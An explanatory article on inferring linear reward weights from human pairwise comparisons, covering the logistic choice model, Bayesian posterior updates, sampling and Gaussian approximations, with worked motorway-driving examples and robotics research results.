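# Inferring reward weights from human preference answers, and how many answers are needed

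## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a method for working out what a person wants from a machine. The person repeatedly compares two behaviours and picks the better one. From these answers, a computer program estimates a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to behaviours the person considers better. The machine can then search for behaviour that earns a high number. Psychologists and statisticians developed most of the mathematics during the twentieth century, roboticists gave the method its present form around 2017, and developers of language models use a closely related method.

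For example, a passenger in a car on a motorway might care about two things, the car's speed and its distance from other cars. Both are easy to measure. The unknown is how much distance the passenger would give up to arrive sooner. Few passengers could give this trade-off as a number, but most can watch two short simulated drives and say which was better.

### Why people compare instead of scoring or demonstrating

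The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh argues in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) that people have trouble assigning precise numbers to what a robot does. She contrasts asking people to "rate the safety of this driving maneuver from 1 to 10" with asking whether one manoeuvre is more or less safe than another.

Scores for two drives show which one the person rated higher and by how much, so they contain more information than a comparison. But people often make larger errors when they score than when they compare, so comparisons can still give more accurate estimates. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which the average noise per answer was often significantly higher for scores. Comparisons gave the more accurate final estimates where their noise was low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that, for large samples,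 the better method depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and on the range of the true values, not on the number of items or answers. If a person scores steadily, scores are the better data. People often assume that comparing is easier, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes this assumption as a reason for the method's popularity.

The other alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert demonstrates the task and a program infers the reward function that would explain the expert's actions. This requires an expert who can do the task well, but a person steering a robot arm with seven joints usually cannot coordinate them all at once. Most adults can drive, but Sadigh points out that they can only show a car how they drive, not how they want it to drive. People tend to think they want a car that drives as they do, but turn out to prefer a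 more defensive one.

Demonstrating is also more work than answering comparison questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares its participants' scores on a standard workload questionnaire with those of people who had taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for hand guiding. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, and there was no evidence that they took more mental effort. The hand-guiding scores came from an earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

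However, learning from comparisons has one large drawback. An answer to "A or B?" takes one of only two values, while the reward function is continuous and may depend on many quantities. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons "very inefficient" for this reason and propose combining it with demonstrations.

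### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. For the car, it records where every vehicle is at each moment and how the car steers, accelerates and brakes. In a comparison, a person is shown two trajectories, A and B, and their choice is recorded. In Sadigh's driving experiments, both trajectories start from the same state and the other vehicle makes the same moves in both, so the person judges only what the car did.

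There are infinitely many possible trajectories, so nobody could assign a separate reward to each. The usual solution is to describe each trajectory by a short list of measured properties, called features, which form a vector φ of length d. For the motorway car, d is 2. The first feature is average speed, in tens of metres per second, and the second is the smallest distance to another car, in tens of metres. A drive with an average speed of 30 metres per second and a smallest distance of 10 metres has φ = (3, 1).

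The reward weights w form a second vector of the same length, which holds how much each feature counts for this person. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum

w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

Suppose the passenger's weights are (2, 1). The drive above then earns 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An extra 5 metres per second is worth one point, the same as an extra 10 metres of clearance. This is the exchange rate that the passenger could not put into words. The program is given φ, so learning the reward function means learning only w.

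A linear reward can still depend nonlinearly on the raw measurements, because the features can be curved functions of them. Sadigh used five features. Two change steeply as the car nears the edge of the road or of its lane, and one is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. Another tracks whether the car points along the road. The last is a bell-shaped function of the distance to the other vehicle, stretched along that vehicle's direction of travel, so the same gap counts differently ahead of the vehicle than beside it. The program adds up each feature over the trajectory. A linear reward can't represent an interaction between features unless the designer supplies it. For example, if clearance matters more to the passenger at high speed than in a traffic jam, no pair of weights on speed and distance can express that, so the designer has to add a feature that combines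 the two.

When a person compares A with B, what matters is the difference between their rewards:

w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·ψ, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B).

The vector ψ is the difference between the two trajectories' features, so whatever they have in common cancels out. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that, in the standard model, ψ is the only thing about a question that affects the answer. Two pairs of drives that look very different on screen are therefore the same question if they have the same ψ.

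### The logistic choice model

A perfectly consistent passenger would pick A whenever w·ψ is positive and B whenever it is negative. Real people waver, above all when the options are close. The logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, allows for this by giving the probability of each answer:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ)).

The number β measures how consistent the passenger's answers are. For β = 1 and passenger weights of (2, 1), the fast drive from before, with features φ(A) = (3, 1), compares with three alternatives as follows.

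| Drive B | ψ | Reward difference w·ψ | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, closest distance 20 m | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 m/s, closest distance 10 m | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 15 m/s, closest distance 10 m | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |

In the top row, A's extra speed exactly offsets B's extra clearance, so the passenger is equally likely to pick either. In the bottom row, B is half as fast as A and has no more clearance, yet the passenger still picks it about one time in twenty.

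Raising β makes the same passenger more reliable. At a reward difference of 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.62 when β is 0.5 and 0.88 when β is 2. At β = 0, every answer is a coin flip, whatever the rewards. As β goes to infinity, the noise disappears and each answer becomes a strict inequality on the weights, either w·ψ > 0 or w·ψ < 0. Many robotics papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Others keep it. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines the same linear reward with an explicit β called the "rationality parameter".

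*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of this logistic curve. One of the simplest, which it traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, starts from odds, the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds must be a difference between two scores, one for each option. Solving for the probability then gives the logistic formula. In the motorway example, a reward difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, which is roughly 2.7 cubed.

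The logistic formula can also be derived by assuming that the passenger's judgement is unsteady. Each time the passenger watches a drive, they perceive its true reward plus a random error, and they pick the drive that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the choices follow the logistic formula exactly. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to data, so choosing the one with the simpler formula makes little difference. Their shared assumption that every option has a single fixed score matters much more. Preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, violate that assumption.

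### Where the pieces came from

The oldest part of this approach is the idea that answers contain random error. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and he used that inconsistency to measure how far apart the two items are. The more consistently an observer prefers one handwriting specimen to another, the farther apart the two are on the observer's scale of excellence, and an even split puts them at the same point. In the simplest version of the law, a specimen preferred 84% of the time is about 1.4 units above the other, where a unit is the typical spread of the observer's impressions of one specimen.

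The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the logistic version in the late 1920s while working on chess ratings. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and the model is now named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that adding options to a menu should not change the odds of choosing one existing option over another.

These models gave each chess player or handwriting specimen its own score. That works when the same few items are compared repeatedly, but a robot may show each trajectory only once. Market researchers had faced a similar problem with products, and from the 1970s on they developed conjoint analysis to get around it. They asked people to judge products described by attributes such as price and size, and estimated how much each attribute mattered. Statisticians similarly extended the Bradley–Terry model by letting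 an item's score depend linearly on its measured properties. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this extension. Research on preference elicitation, in decision analysis and computer science, contributed the idea of choosing each question based on the earlier answers, to burden the person as little as possible.

By 2012 several groups had applied comparisons to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn reward. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, for example, published a Bayesian method in which people compared trajectories. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) combined the linear reward from inverse reinforcement learning with the logistic model for the answers, for robots that move through continuous space among other moving agents. The method updates a probability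 distribution over w by Bayes' rule after every answer. It computes each new pair of trajectories from scratch using volume removal, a rule that favours questions expected to rule out many candidate weights. In a driving simulator with artificial users, this recovered the true weights faster than asking unoptimised questions or choosing questions from a ready-made set.

Sadigh's thesis describes a test with real people. Each participant answered ten questions, which adjusted a set of starting weights, and then rated the resulting driving. Participants preferred it to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could use the method to tailor a car to their own taste. Sadigh attributed this to the limits of the features and the simulator.

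Reward models for language models use the same choice model, but with learned features instead of hand-made ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a linear version, in which a neural network represents the prompt and response as hundreds or thousands of numbers and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Fitting the weights to people's choices is then logistic regression on the differences between the compared responses' features.

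### Two questions

In 2018 Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh explained the method for a wider audience in *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, an article from Sadigh's robotics group, Stanford ILIAD. After describing the linear reward and the choice model, they asked whether a robot can always learn the reward function this way and how many comparisons it needs.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), the conference paper behind the article, reports experiments in which ten people answered 150 questions about simulated driving and ball-tossing, with four features for each task. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed, and about 100 gave reasonable results for the tossing robot. These counts are specific to the two simulators and to features that the researchers picked by hand. A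 person with more consistent judgement might need fewer questions, and a reward with forty features would presumably need more.

After 150 answers, the estimated weights were still more uncertain for two participants than for the rest. Most participants wanted similar driving, but these two differed. One preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of keeping up speed.

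More questions may resolve that sort of uncertainty, but they cannot resolve every kind. Suppose the two drives in every pair the passenger sees have the same clearance. The second entry of ψ is then always zero, so the weight on distance drops out of the formula and no number of answers can reveal it. Or suppose the passenger mostly cares about smooth braking, which is not among the features. The program will still produce weights for speed and distance, but they will misrepresent the passenger's preferences.

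## Updating the posterior after each answer

Before the first question, a program that learns from comparisons assigns a probability to every weight vector w that the passenger might have. This distribution is the prior, p(w). Each answer then raises the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the others. The result is the posterior. After n answers, Bayes' rule gives

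p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer n | w).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each candidate w, the program multiplies the prior by one factor per answer. It then divides each product by the sum of them all (an integral, if w is continuous) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The prior is what the program assumes about the passenger before asking anything. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) starts from a uniform prior, which treats every permitted w alike. The other factors come from the logistic choice model. If the passenger chose A, the factor is the probability of that choice if w were the passenger's true weights. If the passenger chose B, the factor is 1 minus that probability, which is the logistic formula with −ψ in place of ψ. A program can therefore swap the labels whenever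 the passenger chose B and store every answer as a choice of A.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lists rankings and corrections among the other kinds of answer that fit into the same product, if one can specify how likely each response is for a given reward function. The factors can also differ from question to question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the program gives each feature its own consistency value in each question, based on its prediction of which features the person will attend to. If the passenger is likely to watch only the speed in a pair of drives, the value for clearance in that question can be close to zero.

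### One answer at a time

The program does not have to go back to the prior after every answer. The prior times the first n − 1 factors is already proportional to the posterior after n − 1 answers, so

p(w | n answers) ∝ p(w | first n − 1 answers) × P(answer n | w).

The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next. Dividing by the total after every answer doesn't change the final result, because each division scales all the candidates by the same number. The order of the answers doesn't change it either. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, derive both forms of the rule and use the second.

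Both forms require the answers to be independent given w, meaning that someone who already knew w would learn nothing more about the next answer from the previous ones. Otherwise, the last factor would have to be P(answer n | w, earlier answers), since a passenger's reply might depend on what they had said before. Bıyık and colleagues assume that a reply depends only on the current question and the weights. A passenger who picks the faster drive in one pair is still more likely to pick the faster drive in the next, because the same weights influence both choices.

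The update rule still holds when a program chooses its next question based on earlier answers, because the choice depends on w only through answers already in the product and so adds no factor of its own. Memory is more of a problem, because a passenger who recognises a pair of drives may repeat the earlier choice out of habit. That gives no new evidence, but the answer enters the product a second time.

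### Three candidates and two answers

Suppose the motorway passenger has one of three weight vectors. Only speed counts under (1, 0), only distance counts under (0, 1), and both count under (0.6, 0.8), where 10 metres of clearance are worth about 13 metres per second of speed. Each candidate has a prior probability of one third, and β is 1.

In question 1, ψ = (2, −1), so drive A is 20 metres per second faster than B and passes 10 metres closer to another car. In question 2, ψ = (−1, 1), so A is 10 metres per second slower and keeps 10 metres more clearance. The passenger chooses A both times.

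| | w = (1, 0) | w = (0.6, 0.8) | w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Question 1: w·ψ | 2 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Question 1: probability of choosing A | 0.881 | 0.599 | 0.269 |
| Posterior after answer 1 | 0.504 | 0.342 | 0.154 |
| Question 2: w·ψ | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Question 2: probability of choosing A | 0.269 | 0.550 | 0.731 |
| Posterior after answer 2 | 0.311 | 0.432 | 0.258 |

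The three probabilities for question 1 add up to 1.749, and dividing each by this total gives the first posterior. The passenger gave up clearance for speed, so the speed-only candidate rises to about one half and the distance-only candidate falls to less than a sixth. The middle candidate barely moves, because it gave the answer a probability only slightly above one half.

In question 2 the passenger gave up speed for clearance. Someone who cares only about speed was unlikely to give this answer, so the speed-only candidate loses more than a third of its probability. The distance-only candidate recovers part of what it lost. The middle candidate now leads, although it was not the best match for either answer, because it rates A above B in both questions and each of the others does so in only one.

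Updating on both answers at once gives the same result. The products of the two probabilities are 0.237, 0.329 and 0.197, and dividing them by their sum of 0.763 gives the bottom row of the table. The first answer also lowers the predicted chance of A in question 2 from 0.52 to 0.44.

### Cutting planes and soft updates

Real weights can take any value, so the candidates fill a d-dimensional space instead of a short list. Each question defines a plane, w·ψ = 0, containing all the weights that make the two drives equally good. The plane passes through the origin at right angles to ψ, and with two features it is a line. A has the higher reward on one side of it, and B has the higher reward on the other.

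If the passenger never makes a mistake, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. Market researchers built the polyhedral method, a version of conjoint analysis, on this idea. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes a program that starts with a region containing the true weights, cuts it with a plane after each answer, and keeps the side that contains them. In the motorway example, the first answer shows that 10 metres of clearance are worth less to the passenger than 20 metres per second, and the second shows that they are worth more than 10 metres per second. The remaining weights form a wedge about 18 degrees wide, and (0.6, 0.8) is the only one of the three candidates inside it.

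Cuts by planes through the origin do not determine the length of w, because w and 2w always lie on the same side of such a plane. The 2018 conference paper from Stanford ILIAD therefore restricts w to a ball of radius 1, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) does the same.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, showed that hard cutting is the special case of Bayes' rule with a uniform prior and answer probabilities of exactly 1 or 0. If a weight vector contradicts even one answer, its probability is multiplied by zero, and no later answer can restore it.

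The logistic model replaces the sharp cut at the plane with a gradual change. Its factor is one half on the plane, rises towards 1 on the side that agrees with the answer and falls towards 0 on the other. Multiplying by this factor shifts probability towards the side that agrees without ruling out the other. The change is steeper when β is larger or ψ is longer, so a consistent passenger comparing two very different drives produces something close to a cut, while two nearly identical drives produce a factor close to one half everywhere. If the two drives are the same, ψ is zero and the factor is exactly one half everywhere. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that the program then learns nothing, whichever option the person picks.

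The difference matters most when answers conflict. Suppose the program repeats question 1 and the passenger now picks B. Hard cuts leave no weights, because none satisfy both w·ψ > 0 and w·ψ < 0. With the logistic model, the probabilities of the three candidates become 0.093, 0.434 and 0.473. The distance-only candidate, which a hard cut would have eliminated after the first answer, is now the most probable by a small margin.

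An empty region at least shows that something went wrong. Toubia and colleagues describe a worse problem with the earlier polyhedral method, which chose questions so that the region could never become empty. A mistaken answer therefore produced no visible contradiction. The program kept the wrong half of the region, and its estimate could then get no closer to the true weights than the edge of the cut. Toubia and colleagues think this is probably why the method improved accuracy when people made few errors but not when they made many.

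One remedy for wrong answers is to ask every question several times and rule out reward weights according to the majority answer. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses this approach and finds that it needs many more questions. If 10 questions would be enough without errors and up to 27% of answers are wrong, Nowak's bound calls for about 100 repetitions of each question to guarantee the right result with 95% probability. The analysis also assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful for a person who remembers the question.

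Nowak's preferred method keeps every hypothesis and, after each answer, multiplies its weight by a fixed factor that is larger for hypotheses that agree with the answer than for those that disagree. Toubia and colleagues use a similar rule for questions with two options, assuming that the person picks the better option with the same probability in every question. In their simulations, allowing for errors and using an informative prior improved the polyhedral method in the settings where it had been weak.

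These fixed factors ignore how far w lies from the plane, so opposite answers to the same question cancel exactly, but under the logistic model they do not. If the program asks question 1 twice and nothing else, and gets one A and one B, the probabilities of the three candidates go from one third each to 0.194, 0.443 and 0.363. The middle candidate gains because its weights give the two drives almost equal reward, and a person with those weights would often waver between them. Inconsistent answers are therefore evidence under the logistic model that the options are close in reward.

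### Why the posterior has a single peak

If the prior is log-concave, the logistic model ensures that the posterior cannot have several separate peaks, each implying different preferences for the passenger. A function is log-concave if its logarithm never dips below the straight line segment between any two points on the logarithm's graph. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, a review by Saumard and Wellner (2014), gives two examples that cover most priors in this field, namely any Gaussian distribution and a uniform distribution over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. If the designer knows that more of every feature is better, as Katz and colleagues arrange, the prior can also exclude negative weights and stay log-concave, because the remaining part of the ball is still convex.

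The logarithm of the logistic factor is −log(1+exp(−β w·ψ)). As w·ψ increases, this quantity keeps rising, but its slope falls steadily from β to 0. At right angles to ψ it is constant. It is therefore concave in w. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

log p(w | answers) = log p(w) + log P(answer 1 | w) + … + log P(answer n | w) + constant.

With a log-concave prior, the log-posterior is a sum of concave functions, so it stays concave after any number of answers, including contradictory ones. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* for a related model in which people prefer items close to an ideal point. Sadigh and colleagues also use a log-concave distribution over the weights.

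It follows that if two weight vectors both have a posterior density above some level, so does every vector on the line between them. The posterior therefore cannot have two separate peaks, so a program that climbs uphill from any starting point will not get stuck at a lower one. Methods that draw samples from the posterior also benefit. The peak may still be flat, for example along a direction that no answer informs. A Gaussian prior prevents this because its logarithm curves downwards in every direction, which gives the posterior exactly one highest point. Saumard and Wellner also prove that averaging over some of the variables preserves log-concavity, so the posterior for a single weight, such as the one on clearance, has a single peak too.

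The guarantee depends on both the prior and the choice model. If the designer believes that passengers are either hurried or cautious, the prior has two peaks, and the posterior may keep them. Fixed error probabilities also break the guarantee, because each answer then multiplies the density by a factor that jumps from one positive value to another at the plane, and the logarithm of such a step is not concave. After several conflicting answers, separate regions of the space can then tie for the highest probability. Hard cuts avoid this problem because they leave a uniform distribution over a convex region. The theorem also does not apply when the length of w is fixed at exactly 1, because the surface of a ball is not a convex set.

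### Uses of the posterior

A program that reports only the best-fitting weights, without the posterior, does not show how uncertain they are. After the two answers in the example, the best-fitting weights are (0.6, 0.8), but their probability is only 0.43, so they are more likely wrong than right.

The spread of the posterior measures the remaining uncertainty. Canal and colleagues use the posterior mean as their estimate because it has the smallest expected squared error, which equals the sum of the variances of the individual weights. In the example, the mean is (0.57, 0.60), and the error falls from 0.356 before the first question to 0.314 after one answer and 0.312 after two. The second answer changed which candidate leads but hardly narrowed the range of plausible weights.

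The posterior can also be used to predict the passenger's answers about new pairs. The program calculates the probability of each answer under every candidate w, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the posterior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses such averages to decide which question to ask next. Suppose a new pair has ψ = (−2, 1.6), so A is 20 metres per second slower than B and keeps 16 metres more clearance. The reward difference is −2, 0.08 and 1.6 under the three candidates. The probability that the passenger chooses A is 0.52 under the best-fitting weights alone and 0.48 when averaged over the posterior.

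This figure is the chance that the passenger picks A, which differs from the chance that A is better for them. The chance that A is better is 0.69, the combined probability of the two candidates, out of three, that give A the higher reward. Even so, a car that must choose between the two drives should take B to maximize its average reward, because the expected reward of A is 0.17 lower. If only speed matters, A is worse by 2 points, and this possible loss outweighs the smaller gains under the other two candidates. The best-fitting weights, by contrast, give A the higher reward by 0.08.

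For a linear reward, this calculation is simple. The average of w·φ over the posterior equals the posterior mean of w times φ, so the program can rank behaviours using that mean alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir to show that the same holds for policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The policy with the highest expected total reward under an uncertain reward function is the one optimal for the mean reward function. However, the average depends on how the designer scales the candidates. All three in the example have length 1. Doubling the length of one would double its influence on the expected reward, even though that candidate would still rank every pair of drives the same way.

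In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared the posterior mean with the single best-fitting set of weights on five Atari games. They gave their program 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game, with every pair correctly ranked, and it learned a linear reward over 64 features that a neural network had extracted from the screen. They then trained one player on the posterior mean and another on the best-fitting weights. In Enduro, a racing game, the player trained on the mean averaged 488 points and the other averaged 135. In Seaquest, the averages were 735 and 606. In the other three games, the differences were small compared with the variation between plays.

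The mean can still mislead, but the rest of the distribution can help reveal the problem. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing. It scores zero, but it survives for almost 100,000 time steps, and under many of the sampled weights each step earns a little reward. Its mean predicted reward was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, against 31.5 for the same trained player. Choosing by the mean alone would have selected the policy that does nothing, but also checking the low end of the distribution would have ruled it out.

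A low percentile indicates uncertainty, however, and a policy whose value is uncertain may still be good. In Breakout, the player trained on the best-fitting weights scored 401, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but its 5th percentile was −370. Doing nothing had a 5th percentile of 1.0, so a cautious program would have chosen it. No demonstration showed play as good as the 401-point player's, and the comparisons did not establish whether such play was desirable. Brown and colleagues then ranked one game by each of these two policies against the 12 demonstrations and recomputed the posterior. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the high-scoring player and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

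## Computing the posterior and setting the prior

In the three-candidate example, the program added three products and divided each by the total. Real weights are continuous, so the total becomes an integral over every permitted w, and in general no formula gives its value. Even with a Gaussian prior, the posterior is not a Gaussian or any other standard distribution, because each answer multiplies it by another logistic curve. If the answers were measurements with Gaussian errors, the posterior would stay Gaussian, and the program would only have to update a mean and a covariance matrix.

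With few features, a program can evaluate the product on a grid. At 100 values per weight, two features need 10,000 grid points, four need 100 million and ten need 10²⁰. Programs therefore usually draw samples from the posterior or approximate it with a Gaussian.

### Metropolis sampling

Sampling is the more common choice in robotics, according to *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for learning rewards from comparisons. The standard tool is the Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights and records its positions.

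1. Start at any permitted w.
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a small random step to w, with opposite steps equally likely.
3. Compute the prior times all the answer probabilities at w′, and divide by the same product at w. The unknown integral would divide both products, so it cancels.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to w′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at w.
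5. Record the current position, even if it has not changed, and return to step 2.

In the earlier example, the motorway passenger has given two answers. Suppose the prior is uniform on the ball of radius 1 and the algorithm is at w = (0.6, 0.8), where the product of the two answer probabilities is 0.329. If it proposes (0.2, 0.9), where the product is 0.252, the ratio is 0.77, so it moves there with probability 77%. It would never move to (0.9, 0.9), because the prior is zero outside the ball.

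For a move back from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.6, 0.8), the ratio is above 1, so the algorithm always accepts. Over a long run, moves in the two directions balance only if the algorithm spends 0.77 times as long near (0.2, 0.9) as near (0.6, 0.8), which is the ratio of the posterior densities. The same holds for any other pair of points, so the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

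The recorded positions then approximate the posterior distribution. Their average estimates the posterior mean. The share of them with a larger weight on distance than on speed estimates the probability that the passenger weights distance more than speed. To predict the answer to a new question, the program computes the logistic probability at each recorded position and averages the results.

The 2018 conference paper from Stanford ILIAD uses 1,000 samples. If they were independent, an estimated probability would typically be off by less than 0.02. Successive Metropolis samples are correlated, so the real error is larger. Steps that are too small explore slowly, and steps that are too large are mostly rejected. The paper uses an adaptive version of the algorithm, which adjusts its steps to the shape of the region it has already visited.

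The posterior changes with every answer, so a program that picks its questions one at a time has to sample from it again before each question. In the 2018 experiments, sampling and searching for a good pair of trajectories took a total of 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Preparing ten questions at once from a ready-made set of trajectories cut this to between 4 and 6 seconds.

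### A cheaper formula for the answers

To speed up the sampling, the same paper replaces the logistic probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) when the person chooses A, with β fixed at 1. Palan and colleagues use the same shortcut. The logarithm of this expression is w·ψ if the weights give B the higher reward and zero if they give A the higher reward, so the sampler can add up the negative terms without computing a logistic function for every answer. The logarithm is still concave, so the posterior keeps its single peak.

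| w·ψ | Logistic probability | min(1, exp(w·ψ)) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1 |

The shortcut is accurate when the reward difference is large, but too high by a factor of two when the options are equally good. It also treats all weights that agree with an answer alike, however strongly they agree. After the two answers, the shortcut gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, while the logistic formula gives 0.31, 0.43 and 0.26. The middle candidate gains because it agrees with both answers, although only weakly. The resulting posterior is more concentrated than the answers justify. The paper's convergence theorem does not account for this error.

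### The Gaussian approximation

The other approach, the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The program first finds the maximum of the log-posterior, which is easy because there is only one peak. It then computes the matrix of second derivatives at that point, reverses its sign, and inverts it to get the Gaussian's covariance matrix. The more steeply the log-posterior falls away from the peak in some direction, the narrower the Gaussian is in that direction.

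For the motorway passenger, suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for each weight and no correlation. After the same two answers, the peak is at (0.27, 0.13). The matrix of second derivatives there, with its sign reversed, is

| | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.21 | −0.73 |
| Distance | −0.73 | 1.49 |

Each diagonal entry is the 1 from the prior plus the contributions from the two answers. Inverting the matrix gives variances of 0.54 for the weight on speed and 0.80 for the weight on distance, with a correlation of 0.40. The answers therefore narrow down the weight on speed more than the weight on distance. The correlation is positive because the passenger once gave up clearance for speed and once gave up speed for clearance, so if one weight is high, the other is probably high too.

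A Gaussian is symmetric, but the true posterior may not be, especially after a few decisive answers. Suppose speed is the only feature, its weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, β is 2, and the passenger prefers a drive that is 20 metres per second faster. The posterior then peaks at 0.49, but its mean is 0.73, because the answer makes negative weights unlikely and leaves a long tail of positive ones. The Laplace approximation would give 0.49 as the mean. Expectation propagation is slower but usually more accurate. It approximates each answer's factor by a Gaussian in turn and repeats until the approximations stop changing.

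### Rewards that are not linear

The Laplace approximation is especially useful when the reward isn't a weighted sum. A passenger might prefer 30 metres per second to any faster or slower speed, which no weight on speed alone can express. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, drop the weights and treat the reward as an unknown function of the features.

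Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Under this prior, the rewards of any finite set of trajectories follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and trajectories with similar features probably have similar rewards. Answers depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward function would not affect them. The researchers remove this ambiguity by setting the reward to zero at one arbitrary point.

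After n comparisons, the person has seen up to 2n trajectories, and the program searches for the 2n rewards that maximize the posterior. As before, it computes a covariance matrix from the curvature at the peak, but it models the answers with the Thurstone–Mosteller curve instead of the logistic one. To predict a new trajectory's reward, it combines the estimated rewards of the old ones, giving more influence to those with similar features.

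Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that played a form of mini-golf. Ten people each gave different scores to eight targets, and the robot had to learn from comparisons how fast and at what angle to hit the ball. A linear reward always favours an extreme speed and angle, so it can never rank a target in the middle highest. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of a person's answers to new questions, and the linear model predicted 62%. People rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 on average and the linear model's 3.4. Each person answered only five test questions, so the accuracies are rough, but the difference in ratings is large.

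This flexibility requires more data. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up in tasks with two and four features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot with ten features, all raw measurements such as joint angles and velocities. After 200 questions on this task, the Gaussian process was still improving but remained behind the linear model. A linear model with ten features has only ten unknowns, while a Gaussian process has to learn the reward separately in each part of a ten-dimensional space. Neural networks are even more flexible, and Bıyık and colleagues say these typically need tens of thousands of comparisons.

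### Priors from demonstrations

For a linear reward, the designer also has to choose a prior over the weights. The usual prior is uniform on the ball of radius 1. Palan and colleagues call this a natural choice when nothing is known about the person except that the weights have length at most 1. But it gives the same density to the weights of a passenger who wants to crash as to those of one who wants to avoid crashing, so the program has to use questions to rule out the first.

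A demonstration can do much of that work in advance. Palan and colleagues assume that a person with weights w is more likely to demonstrate a trajectory if its reward is higher, and multiply the uniform prior by

exp(β_D w·φ(D))

for each demonstrated trajectory D. The number β_D describes how reliably the person demonstrates what they want, and designers set it separately from β. Suppose the motorway passenger demonstrates the drive with features (3, 1), and β_D is 0.5. The probabilities of the speed-only, mixed and distance-only candidates then change from one third each to 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17.

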